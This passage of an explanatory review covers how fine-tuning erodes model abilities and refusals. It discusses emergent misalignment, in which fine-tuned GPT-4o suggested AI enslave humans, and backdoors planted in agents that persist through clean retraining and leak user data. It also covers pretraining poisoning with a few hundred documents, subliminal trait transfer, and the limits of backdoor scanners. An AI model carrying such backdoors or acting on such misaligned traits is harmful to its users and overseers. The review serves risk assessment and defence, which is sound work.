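*HyperRepair* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on model repair, reports results for a larger model, a Qwen with seven billion parameters. The model originally solved 39.3% of a set of mathematics problems and 56.1% of a set of programming tasks. After LoRA fine-tuning to sort voice commands into seven types, it solved 0% of the mathematics problems and 1.8% of the programming tasks, perhaps because it had learned to answer everything with a label.

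Tang and colleagues then attached a small network that corrects the model's final internal signals and switches off for the specialist task. A second network generates this add-on based on how fine-tuning changed the model's signals on 150 general prompts. With the add-on, the score recovered to 35.8% in mathematics and 36.0% in programming. Much of the ability had probably survived fine-tuning, because the fine-tuned weights stayed frozen and the add-on was about 0.13% of the model's size.

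Across six test models, the method reached 93.4% of the base models' average general score and kept 99.5% of the specialist score. On several tests the repaired models beat the base model, which suggests that the add-on also taught them something new. Those gains make the general average somewhat overstate the recovery, which was incomplete on other tests. One Llama model's mathematics score, for example, fell from 19.9% to 0% and recovered only to 9.4%.

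### The price of preventing losses

Including general examples in the training data did not consistently reduce forgetting in experiments by Thede and colleagues. They tried replacing the legal dataset with a general one and, separately, removing the general half of the legal dataset. With each change, some abilities held up better and others worse, so the specialist subject matter was not the main cause of the losses.

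They also tried two ways of keeping the model close to where it started: merging, which here means blending the trained weights with the original ones, and LoRA with a low rank. Both reduced forgetting but left the model with less legal skill. Giving the trained model more weight in the blend improved legal skill but weakened other abilities, as did raising LoRA's rank or learning rate. None of the merging methods they compared avoided this trade-off.

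Harmon and colleagues had even less success. In two of the three models they tried, blending a little of the base model into the trained model lowered performance. They suspect the weights had moved too far apart during training to blend well.

Choosing the training examples more carefully is another option. Jung, Pandia and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-DRIFT*, ask the user for a small set of target questions and a reference set of prompts on which the model's behaviour should stay the same. They calculate the ideal change to the weights and then pick the examples that together come closest to producing it. When the limits on drift and on total movement both apply, the ideal change points along

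−(F + αI)⁻¹g

where g is the gradient of the error on the target questions, F measures how strongly each direction affects the reference answers, I is the identity matrix and α is set by the amount of drift allowed. Suppose two directions would help the target equally, but F is 24 for one and 0 for the other. With α = 1, the ideal change goes 25 times further in the harmless direction.

In the medical experiment, the method selected 500 of 2,000 exam questions to train a seven-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on MedQA rose by 1.5 points, compared with 2.1 to 3.9 points for four other selection methods. The score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell by 3.8 points, compared with 6.2 to 8.3 points for the other methods.

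That loss is smaller, but the trade-off is not clearly better. Jung and colleagues' method lost about 2.5 points on TruthfulQA for each point gained on MedQA, while random selection lost about 2.1. With only three runs of each, the difference could be noise, but a builder might do as well by training on fewer random examples. The medical data was a hard case because 77% of the candidate questions helped the target partly through directions that also affected the reference answers.

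On general instruction data, where the figure was 26%, the method improved instruction following by 4.1 points with no loss of general knowledge. Random selection improved instruction following by 3.5 points but reduced general knowledge by 0.8, and its results again varied widely between runs. The method protects only the abilities that the reference set covers, so if a hospital left Finnish patient records out of that set, its model could still lose its ability to work in Finnish.

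## Fine-tuning experiments on safety behaviour

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, along with its other learned behaviours. M42 trained its model to avoid fewer clinical questions. The company presumably did not want the model to help someone forge a prescription, but training a model to comply with requests more often could make it more likely to do both.

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat gave more harmful replies after training on ordinary collections of instructions and answers. The data contained nothing harmful, so a user could cause this change without intending to.

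### Scores that move in both directions

*Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* (Khan, Winecoff and colleagues, 2026) analysed the safety behaviour of 100 models. These included widely used medical and legal derivatives, and open models compared with derivatives produced under controlled conditions. Harmless fine-tuning greatly changed scores on both general safety benchmarks and field-specific benchmarks, but in no consistent direction. Models often improved on some benchmarks and got worse on others.

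Khan and colleagues conclude that safety behaviour is not stable under ordinary fine-tuning, so tests of the starting model do not show whether models derived from it are safe. But contradictory benchmark scores could have two causes. Safety may have several parts that change separately, so that a model refuses fewer requests for help with a crime while giving less biased legal advice. Or the benchmarks may measure safety poorly, so that some of the change in scores is measurement error. Testing more models would not distinguish between these explanations. Doing so would require repeated training runs and human review of the answers.

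A more controlled comparison comes from Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*. They fine-tuned four small models on up to five kinds of harmless data, always with the same LoRA recipe, and averaged each model's refusal rate over seven sets of harmful requests. Of the 16 derivatives, 15 refused less than their starting models. The changes are in percentage points:

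| Starting model | Refusal rate before | Mathematics | Code | General instructions | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | – | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | – | – |

The type of fine-tuning data does not reliably predict how much safety behaviour a model loses. Training on code barely changed Qwen's refusals but eliminated nearly all of the smaller Llama's. The closest case to the hospital's is the larger Llama trained on medical data, which lost 23.8 points, though M42 used far more data and added preference training.

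The averages also hide large differences between benchmarks. The same medical derivative refused 79.5% of the requests in HarmBench and 22.1% of those in AdvBench, another set of harmful requests. A second medical derivative in the same paper, made from the smaller Llama, showed the opposite pattern, refusing 57.5% in HarmBench and 81.5% in AdvBench. Neither set is consistently harder, so a hospital that ran only one could get a very different impression of a model's safety depending on which it chose.

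Seth and colleagues trained each derivative once, so the table does not show how much the results would vary between runs. A refusal rate is also a narrow measure, because a model that refused everything would score perfectly.

Their two case studies show how a builder could miss the change. The second medical derivative was trained on 8,000 doctor-patient consultations. Its score on medical exam questions fell only from 52.5% to 50.6%, but its HarmBench refusals fell from 87.0% to 57.5%, and it began to answer questions about making illegal drugs. A repair that blended in safer weights layer by layer raised refusals to 72.0% in about four seconds without hurting the exam score. A cruder repair at full strength cut refusals to 13.5% and the clinical score to 20.7%.

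In the other case, a lending assistant trained on 1,035 loan decisions lost only 4 points on general harmful requests. On prompts designed to elicit unfair lending, its refusals fell from 8.3% to zero, and the share of answers that justified a decision by sex, religion or another protected attribute rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. Every percentage in that test is a multiple of 1/24, so it may have covered only 24 answers. If so, the drop that Seth and colleagues describe as a collapse was from two refusals to none, while biased justifications rose from 16 answers to 23. The rise in biased justifications is better evidence of a real problem.

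### Medical derivatives and customer messages

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared several public medical models with their starting models and found no significant safety benefit overall. UltraMedical was consistently safer than its starting models, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe than theirs. The result for Google's MedGemma depended on model size. The UltraMedical result suggests that medical training does not have to weaken safety.

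Refusal tests miss some failures. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) compared Qwen3-8B with a medically fine-tuned version on six measures, including whether the model kept its priorities stable, coped with contradictory information and treated demographic groups alike. The medical version did worse on all six. Because this was a single pair of models, the result is a reason to test for these failures but weak evidence about medical fine-tuning in general.

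Reported safety losses vary widely. In *SafeGene* (2026), which covers five model families and four tasks, the average success rate of attacks rose from 32.2% to 39.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* reports a much bigger change in chat models with up to eight billion parameters. After training on 5,000 real messages from a booking-support service, strong refusals fell from an average of 42.6% to single digits. The damage was worst when the messages still contained personal data. Hospital correspondence is full of personal data, so if the result holds there, the hospital has a reason beyond privacy to remove that data before training.

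### Losses in languages nobody tested

Most of these tests were in English. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, presented at ICML in 2026, covers Llama, Qwen and Gemma models fine-tuned on the same kind of harmless data in nine languages. In some settings, the rate at which a model complied with unsafe requests rose fourfold. The change depended on both the training language and the test language, and scores for general ability did not reveal it.

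In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) studied one small multilingual model, Tiny Aya Global. They trained it on 600 harmless instructions, each in English, Korean and Chinese, and repeated the training with three random seeds, which fix random choices such as the order of the examples. They then asked it 291 harmful questions and used a guard (an automatic safety classifier) to label the answers. The share of answers flagged rose from 5.2% to 17.9% in Korean. In English it rose by 0.9 points, a change too small to distinguish from zero.

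When Nikkumbh and colleagues removed the Korean training data and trained only on English and Chinese, the Korean rate still reached about 18%, so the Korean data was not the cause. Refusals also fell by 9.3 points in Swahili, which was never in the training data. If a hospital fine-tunes a model in English and uses it to serve patients in Finnish, the model could therefore lose safety behaviour in Finnish without the hospital's English tests showing a problem.

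The team also tried random weight changes as large as those from training. These produced no detectable rise, which fits the theoretical argument that the direction of a weight change matters more than its size.

### Emergent misalignment

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code, each paired with code that contained a security flaw, with no comment or warning. After training, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.

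Betley and colleagues asked the fine-tuned GPT-4o eight open questions unrelated to its fine-tuning, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and used another copy of GPT-4o to score the answers for harm. They classed 20% of the answers as misaligned, including claims that AI should enslave humans, praise for Nazi ideology and illegal advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The rate was about 50% when they fine-tuned the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models showed almost no effect. They named the phenomenon emergent misalignment.

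In control experiments by Betley and colleagues, a model trained in a very similar way on secure code did not become misaligned, so coding data alone does not explain the effect. A model trained on the same insecure code also did not become misaligned when the users in the examples had explicitly asked for it, for instance for teaching. The researchers suggest that the model picks up the apparent intent behind the examples, which is helpful when the user requested flawed code but malicious when the assistant supplies it unasked.

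For comparison, they also trained models to comply with harmful requests. These models complied but did not show the same broad misalignment, whereas the insecure-code models still refused most explicitly harmful requests. A model could therefore score fairly well on a refusal benchmark of the kind Seth and colleagues used, yet suggest murder, without being asked, to a user who complains about her husband.

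A base model with no safety training also became misaligned, so the effect does not depend on how a company trains its chatbot after pretraining. This result is harder to interpret than the others because the base model answered everything with code. The researchers had to set their questions inside a web-programming task, where an answer could count both as insecure code and as misalignment.

Stopping training early does not look like an easy fix. Betley and colleagues tested a Qwen coding model every ten steps and found that it began to give more misaligned answers than the secure-code version after about 40 steps. Its rate of insecure coding had begun to diverge before that and kept rising. They also trained models with a backdoor, which showed the misalignment only when the prompt contained a particular trigger.

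### A persona inside the model

One explanation is that many kinds of bad behaviour share a cause inside the model. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for this cause with a sparse autoencoder. This tool breaks a model's internal signals into separate features, which researchers can often link to a recognisable kind of text. They compared the features before and after fine-tuning and found several that correspond to misaligned characters. A "toxic persona" feature most strongly controlled the misalignment, and its activity could be used to predict whether a model would become misaligned.

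On this account, fine-tuning on insecure code strengthens a feature that the model also uses to represent malicious people, which then affects replies unrelated to code. The change may be shallow. Wang and colleagues realigned a misaligned model by fine-tuning it on a few hundred harmless examples, much as small models in earlier experiments quickly recovered abilities that fine-tuning had only suppressed.

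The hospital would want to know whether mistakes in medical training data could cause this. Betley and colleagues describe later experiments in which training on deliberately bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports produced misalignment rates of up to 40%, but nearly all the examples in that training data were bad. In one experiment by Wang and colleagues, the effect appeared only when at least 75% of the coding examples were insecure. A few wrong answers among M42's 1.4 billion tokens are unlikely to do the same, although the threshold may differ for medicine. Most of the datasets also came at least partly from other language models. When Wang and colleagues used wrong answers written by people, the resulting misalignment correlated closely with incoherence.

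A text-only test may also understate the problem in a model that reads images. Gulati and Raval, in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, trained a small Gemma model on narrowly harmful data and measured 71% misalignment with images and 41% with text alone.

### Does the term cover too much?

*Nature* published the referees' reports on *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. One referee objected to both words in the term "emergent misalignment", because "emergent" has an established meaning in the study of complex systems that does not fit here, and "misalignment" is not well defined. The paper counts an answer that praises Nazis and an answer that suggests raiding the medicine cabinet as the same kind of event. The other referee, who recommended acceptance, pointed out that the count also mixes models that would harm people as a means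 to something else with models that express pleasure in harm.

The sceptical referee also thought the result was less surprising than it looked. Earlier research had found that a single direction in a model's internal signals largely governs refusal, so narrow training might weaken refusals everywhere. This explanation does not fit the control experiments well. It predicts that the insecure-code models would comply with most explicit requests for harm, but they still refused most of them.

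The referee also questioned the strength of the evidence, noting that every model except GPT-4o had a misalignment rate of about 3% or less on a preregistered set of questions, and that nobody had adequately checked the GPT-4o judge against human raters. The published paper partly answers the first point with the high rate for GPT-4.1 and with replications by other groups in many models. It defends automated judges mainly by citing their general record of matching human preferences.

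The difference between 20% and zero is too large to dismiss as noise, given that the controls also stay near zero. The 20% figure itself means much less, because it is an average over eight questions that the researchers selected and it changes when they ask for answers formatted as code. Betley and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may not predict harm in practical use. The finding gives a hospital reason to ask a derivative model open questions as well as forbidden ones, but the percentage is of little use for estimating risk.

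### Unstable scores

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how much unimportant changes affect a safety score. They fine-tuned a Llama model with one billion weights and a Mistral model with seven billion on two general instruction datasets, using five random seeds, and saved 150 checkpoints in all. They then tested each checkpoint on 440 unsafe requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark.

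In the most extreme case, the same Llama model fine-tuned with the same data and settings complied with 73% or 82% of the requests, depending only on the seed. Results also varied between repeated tests of a single fine-tuned model, generally by more than they did before fine-tuning. A researcher who trained one model with each of two repair methods could easily mistake a lucky seed for a better method.

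Even so, compliance rose substantially in every case. It rose much less when the model trained on its own answers to the same questions, which suggests that most of the increase comes from new content or a new style and little from the fine-tuning process itself.

Fraser and colleagues describe their starting models as instruction-tuned, but their paper links to Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, the names Meta and Mistral use for the pretrained versions. If they used the pretrained versions, the models had little safety training to lose, and the higher scores may partly reflect the models learning to answer questions at all.

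### When the judge is wrong

Averaging over more runs reduces random variation but doesn't correct a mistake that a judge makes every time. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found such a mistake in Llama Guard, Meta's widely used safety classifier. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with four billion weights on multiple-choice science questions that are answered with a single letter. The model then often gave single-letter answers to harmful requests too. Llama Guard labelled many of these replies unsafe, although a single letter gives no help with a harmful request.

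Before training, the guard flagged 27.0% of the Qwen model's replies to 1,840 unsafe questions. After the multiple-choice training it flagged 48.7%, but at least part of that increase came from the model losing the ability to write sentences rather than becoming less safe. After training on school mathematics, which required the model to write out its working, it flagged only 8.5%. That figure is more believable because the model was still writing ordinary text, and it suggests that harmless fine-tuning can make a model safer.

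The choice of benchmark could also reverse the result. After fine-tuning on the same mathematics problems, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model was less harmful than before on SORRY-Bench but more harmful on another set of clearly malicious requests. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also compared Llama Guard's classifications with those of a judge that records only whether the model complied. In the smallest Llama model, harmful replies often became rarer during training while compliance rose. This can happen because a model can answer a dangerous question in a harmless way. Some of the contradictions that Khan and colleagues found may have the same source.

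Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring the coherence of replies as well as their safety. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues report that purpose-built safety classifiers can lose their safety behaviour when fine-tuned on entirely harmless data. A builder who relies on such a classifier as a guard should therefore retest it after adapting it.

### Checking the guard against people

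Nikkumbh and colleagues tested whether the rise in harmful Korean answers was real. They first labelled 120 answers by hand, 30 in each of four languages. Their Qwen guard model matched the labels on 24 of the 30 Korean answers, the minimum they had set. Three other automatic judges matched the labels on only 18 to 22.

They then asked three native Korean speakers from outside the team to read answers without knowing whether each came from the model before or after training. All three found more unsafe answers after training, with rises of 6.0, 10.4 and 9.6 points. These are roughly 40% to 75% of the 14.1-point rise that the guard measured on the prompts the first reader saw.

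After fine-tuning, the guard also flagged 5.5 points more of the Korean answers to harmless questions, apparently in part because of how the fine-tuned model wrote. Subtracting those 5.5 points from the average rise of 12.7 points over three seeds leaves 7.2, with a 95% interval from 2.0 to 12.4. This rough correction requires no human readers, and its result falls within the range that the human readers gave.

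The evidence from human readers has weaknesses. One of the paper's authors had also read answers without knowing their source and found no statistically clear rise in unsafe ones, with 5 before training and 11 after on 145 prompts. The outside readings were exploratory, and only two of four readers detected a rise on a model from a second family, Granite.

### What can be said despite the noise

The fall in refusals is unlikely to be due to chance. Of the 16 derivatives that Seth and colleagues made, 15 refused less and one did not change. If rises and falls were equally likely, all 15 changes would be falls about once in 33,000 tries. The real odds are less extreme because the derivatives shared starting models, a recipe and a set of tests. Consistent errors by the judge are a more plausible explanation than chance, but the evidence from the Korean readers makes it hard to believe that they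 account for the whole fall. Harmless fine-tuning often weakens refusals, though the rise in unsafe answers measured by a guard model could easily be twice the real one.

Fine-tuning does not always make models less safe. UltraMedical became safer, and the Qwen model fine-tuned on mathematics probably did too. Fewer refusals also do not always mean more harm. In English, the refusal rate of Nikkumbh and colleagues' model on harmful requests was 5.3 points lower after training, but the guard's ratings showed no clear increase in unsafe answers.

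Contradictory scores alone also could not establish that fine-tuning had changed how the 100 models tested by Khan and colleagues behaved. The repeated runs and the human readers' assessments show that fine-tuning sometimes does change behaviour, and no one has found a reliable way to predict the size or direction of the change from the training data. The hospital therefore has no good grounds for applying Meta's safety results to M42's model, whatever the law requires.

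If the hospital tests the model itself, it will need more prompts than it might expect. Suppose fine-tuning raises the true rate of harmful answers from 5% to 12%. With 50 prompts per model, the standard error of the difference is about 5.5 points, so a 7-point gap would usually not be statistically significant. With 300 prompts per model, the standard error falls to about 2.3 points, and the same gap would usually be significant. The hospital should also run harmless questions through the same guard to check the guard, and have a clinician read a sample of answers without knowing which model wrote them.

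## Experiments on hidden behaviour passed from one model to the next

If harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals and mathematical ability, it might also weaken a backdoor. In experiments, clean training has sometimes removed most of a planted behaviour and sometimes almost none of it. So if someone had planted a backdoor in the Llama model that M42 started from, M42's further training might have removed it or left it almost intact.

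### Retraining on clean data

In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted a harmful action in three coding models with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights. They then trained the models, as an unsuspecting developer would, to work as software agents, which edit files and run commands by themselves. Before this training, the models took the harmful action in all 100 test cases meant to trigger it. After supervised fine-tuning on clean examples, they took it in 8, 20 and 7 cases. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the models for fixing software faults, left the counts at 7, 20 and 8.

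A rate of 7% is still dangerous in an agent that works all day. If exposures are independent, ten of them give a 52% chance of triggering the action at least once. In a second set of tests, the largest model's rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. Chance could easily produce a rise of that size in 100 cases, but the tests show more firmly that reinforcement learning failed to remove the remaining behaviour.

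Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) reported a worse outcome in *Malice in Agentland*. After fine-tuning on thousands of clean examples, their tampered agents still leaked user data in more than 90% of tool-use tests and 100% of web-browsing tests. Success at ordinary tasks improved at first, so a developer tracking only that measure would have seen no sign of the leaks. Reinforcement learning on another tampered model raised its success at ordinary tasks from 35.4% to 45.3% and left its leak rate at 99.6%. The reward depended only on completing the task, so the model was not penalised for leaking data.

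How strongly each team planted the behaviour may explain part of the difference. The starting rate of misbehaviour is not a good measure of this strength, because a model that misbehaves in every test cannot score any higher. When Zhan and colleagues compared versions of a model, more of the behaviour survived in those where it had been planted more strongly. Boisvert and colleagues planted theirs heavily, in a quarter to a half of the earlier training examples.

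The content of the clean training matters too. Zhan and colleagues found that a backdoor survived better when later training changed the weights in directions compatible with it. In the largest tool-use run by Boisvert and colleagues, only 70 of the 5,000 clean examples came from the airline tasks used in the test. But similar data is not enough, since the leak rate stayed at 100% in the web test, where the clean examples came from the same source as the tampered ones. Clean examples do not contain the input that activates the backdoor, so they never teach the model a better response to it.

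An attacker can also anticipate the buyer's training and try to make the harmful action survive it. When Zhan and colleagues tried this with the 7-billion-parameter model, the action survived supervised fine-tuning in 74% of cases and reinforcement learning in 76%.

### Tampering that starts in the pretraining data

An attacker may not need access to the model. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, pretrained models on 100 billion tokens of web text, at most 0.1% of it tampered with, and then turned them into agents using only clean data. The harmful action was rare after pretraining because the models could not yet follow the conversation format. It emerged when clean fine-tuning taught them that format, and it largely survived preference training and reinforcement learning.

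The final rates depended on the model's size and on what activated the backdoor. When the activating text occurred naturally in a user's request, the action appeared in 51.9% of tests with the 1.7-billion-weight model and 92.7% with the 4-billion-weight model. When an attacker had to place the text in material the agent read, the rates were 4.0% and 10.5%.

These figures are not comparable with those of Zhan and colleagues, who gave each model one try per case. Hu and colleagues gave each model 32 tries per test and counted the test as a success if any try produced the action. If every request were equally vulnerable, a 92.7% success rate over 32 tries would mean about 8% per try. The average would be higher if some requests were more vulnerable than others.

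The tampered 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks and the clean one 58.3%, so ordinary tests did not reveal the tampering. Some tampering is easier to detect. The largest model that Zhan and colleagues used solved 33.7% of a set of software tasks before they planted the backdoor and 6.7% afterwards. A buyer who knew the original score would notice the drop.

### How many documents are enough

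Earlier researchers often assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data. That would make large models hard to poison, because they train on so much text. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, varying the number of poisoned documents and the amount of clean text.

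At every model size, the attack worked with 250 poisoned documents but not with 100, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents made up about 420,000 of 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack's success against a Llama model with eight billion weights.

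The pretraining runs planted a simple behaviour in which the model produced gibberish when a certain phrase appeared. Souly and colleagues did not test whether it would survive the training that turns a base model into a chatbot. In an experiment with a different behaviour, further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Anthropic says in its account of the project that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. It adds that an attacker's main difficulty is getting documents into the training data, rather than writing enough of them.

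The experiments by Hu and colleagues fill part of this gap. They used up to about 100 million tokens of tampered text, some 240 times as much as the 250 documents contained. But their 4-billion-weight model still sometimes took the harmful action when the tampered share was only 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens. An amount of text similar to the 250 documents can therefore teach a model a harmful action rather than just gibberish, though less reliably than the largest amount does.

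### Traits that travel through unrelated data

A model can also pass on a trait through data that shows no sign of it. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment in these steps:

1. An instruction tells the teacher model that it loves cats. The teacher then continues lists of three-digit numbers.
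2. A filter discards every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. The student, a fresh copy of the same model, fine-tunes on 10,000 of the remaining replies without seeing the instruction.
4. The researchers ask the student about its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

Other experimenters add a control student, trained on numbers that the same model generated without the instruction. This student does not acquire the preference, so training on numbers alone is not enough to cause it.

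Cloud and colleagues found no such transfer between independently trained models, and they offered a mathematical reason. Let Δ be the small difference between the teacher's weights and those of the base model that both share. On an input x, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about Jₓ·Δ, where Jₓ is the gradient. A training step that reduces this difference moves the student along (Jₓ·Δ)Jₓ. The overlap of that step with Δ is

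(Jₓ·Δ)²

which is never negative. Whatever the input, a small step therefore cannot move the student away from the teacher along Δ.

A model with two weights, a and b, and output ax₁ + bx₂ illustrates this. The teacher and student both start with a = b = 1. The teacher's a is then raised to 1.1, which gives it the trait of a higher output on the input (1, 0). The student trains only on (1, 1), where the teacher outputs 2.1 and the student 2.0. Closing the gap raises each of the student's weights by 0.05, so its output on (1, 0) rises to 1.05, and it acquires half the trait from a seemingly unrelated input. A student that started with a = 0.5 and b = 2 would output 2.5 on (1, 1). Training would lower both weights by 0.2, and its output on (1, 0) would fall from 0.5 to 0.3, further from the teacher's.

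In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) looked for the same process inside two open chat models. Telling the teacher to love an animal shifted its internal signals in one main direction, and training the student on numbers the teacher generated shifted the student's signals in a closely aligned direction. Undoing the student's shift removed more than half of its new preference. They argue that much of this direction's effect on unrelated text is specific to one model, which would explain why other models learn little from the numbers.

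The effect is fragile. In one experiment, Nief and colleagues found that 50.4% of a Qwen student's answers named wolves when it had the same standing instructions as in training. With no instructions the rate was 12.9%, close to the 8.9% before training. The effect also disappeared when they used full fine-tuning instead of LoRA. However, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found it under full fine-tuning in a model with 160 million weights. LoRA is therefore not strictly necessary, though it may still matter in larger models.

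Tang, Anand and Paulo also tested whether the two models have to share a base. They counted how many students ended up with a stronger preference for the teacher's animal than any control student had, and measured how much the preference rose in those students. The results below are for small models from the Pythia family, with one comparison against the OLMo family:

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them (percentage points) |
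|---|---|---|
| Same base model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

A shared base model makes transfer much stronger and more frequent, but some transfer occurs without one. The percentages do not estimate how often transfer happens in practice, because they depend on the training settings the researchers tried. Many of the strongest results between different Pythia models came after long training that also damaged the student's general use of language.

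The advantage of a shared base mostly disappeared when students trained on the teacher's probabilities for all possible next tokens. In these experiments, a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. The data included probabilities for animal names, and removing the names sharply reduced transfer in a related test, so this data was more directly related to the preference than the lists of numbers were.

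Ordinary prose can also carry a preference from one model family to another. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes an experiment by Draganov and colleagues in which a set of concise answers transferred a preference this way, and none of their defences reliably detected the bias in the data. Testing the student can also miss the effect if the test covers only the teacher's trait. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), students often gained related traits too, sometimes more strongly than the teacher's own trait.

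A model's lineage therefore matters for safety as well as ownership. Before training on another model's outputs, a developer needs to know what traits that model has and whether it shares a base with the student, since reading the data may reveal neither. The Mistral model whose replies M42 used does not descend from Llama, which is somewhat reassuring. But those replies were preference data, and *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that hidden traits in deliberately selected preference data can pass to different models. It also presents a method for recovering a description of the trait from the data, which would give a developer something to look for. Most of the measured traits are harmless, such as a fondness for an animal, so the results are weak evidence of how readily dangerous traits would spread in commercial training.

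### Scanning a model for backdoors

A buyer who cannot count on retraining can try to inspect the model. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that Microsoft built for models with downloadable weights. It relies on the tendency of many backdoored models to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. The scanner generates text from the model under 510 different settings, collects fragments that keep recurring, and adds them to ordinary prompts. A fragment is suspicious if the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt and the replies become less varied and very different from usual.

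The scanner needs the model's files but no further training or prior knowledge of the backdoor. According to AI News, it detected 36 of 41 models (about 88%) with a backdoor that produced a fixed reply, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Thirteen models are too few to show that the false-alarm rate is low. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still flag none of the 13 about 5% of the time.

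Detection is harder when the planted behaviour varies. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that on a task involving insecure code, the scanner found a working trigger in most but not all of six models. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that it works best on fixed replies, may miss other kinds of backdoor and should be one defence among several. A clean scan therefore proves little by itself, even leaving aside the theorem that some backdoors are undetectable. The scanner also cannot repair a model that it flags. (Malicious code hidden in a model's files is a separate problem, which ordinary malware scanners address.)

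The reliance on memorised examples may be a serious limitation. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) sampled 512 outputs from a backdoored model of their own and found that only one related to the planted behaviour. They instead fine-tune a trusted model until its internal activations match the suspect model's on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The two models should then differ most on prompts near the backdoor, because the trusted model has never learned it.

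They ranked 518 groups of prompts by the size of this disagreement and scored the quality of the ranking, with 1 being perfect. On four backdoored models from other researchers, the method scored between 0.40 and 0.91, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for random ordering. They had included a few groups of prompts chosen to lie near the backdoors, so an auditor whose prompts contained nothing similar might see no warning. The method produces a list for a person to read, so it has no false-alarm rate to compare with Microsoft's.

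False alarms can make even a sensitive detector useless. Boisvert and colleagues tested one that compares a model's weights before and after fine-tuning, then checks for unusual activity while the model runs. It caught every malicious case but also flagged 97% of harmless tool-use tasks and all harmless web tasks, largely because its examples of normal behaviour came from different data.

Knowing what a backdoor does may not be enough to find what activates it. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers that depend on meaning, such as a belief that the year is 2028, rather than on a fixed string. They specified the harmful action in advance, but their tools worked only on toy backdoors and failed in more realistic settings.

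All these detectors need access to the model's weights or internal signals, so the hospital could use them on the M42 file but not on a hosted copy.

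## Surveys of public model repositories

Experiments on selected models provide little evidence about the average public derivative. Surveys of Hugging Face cover far more models in much less depth. The repository holds more than 3 million models, according to a company figure reported in Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026). Nobody can test that many, so the surveys rely mostly on what uploaders write about their own models.

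Nvidia, the chipmaker, has agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported on 4 December that the purchase still needed regulators' approval. *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the US Justice Department is asking whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI. Ownership also matters to researchers because Hugging Face decides which details uploaders can record and who sees its download logs.

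### Family trees from declared parents

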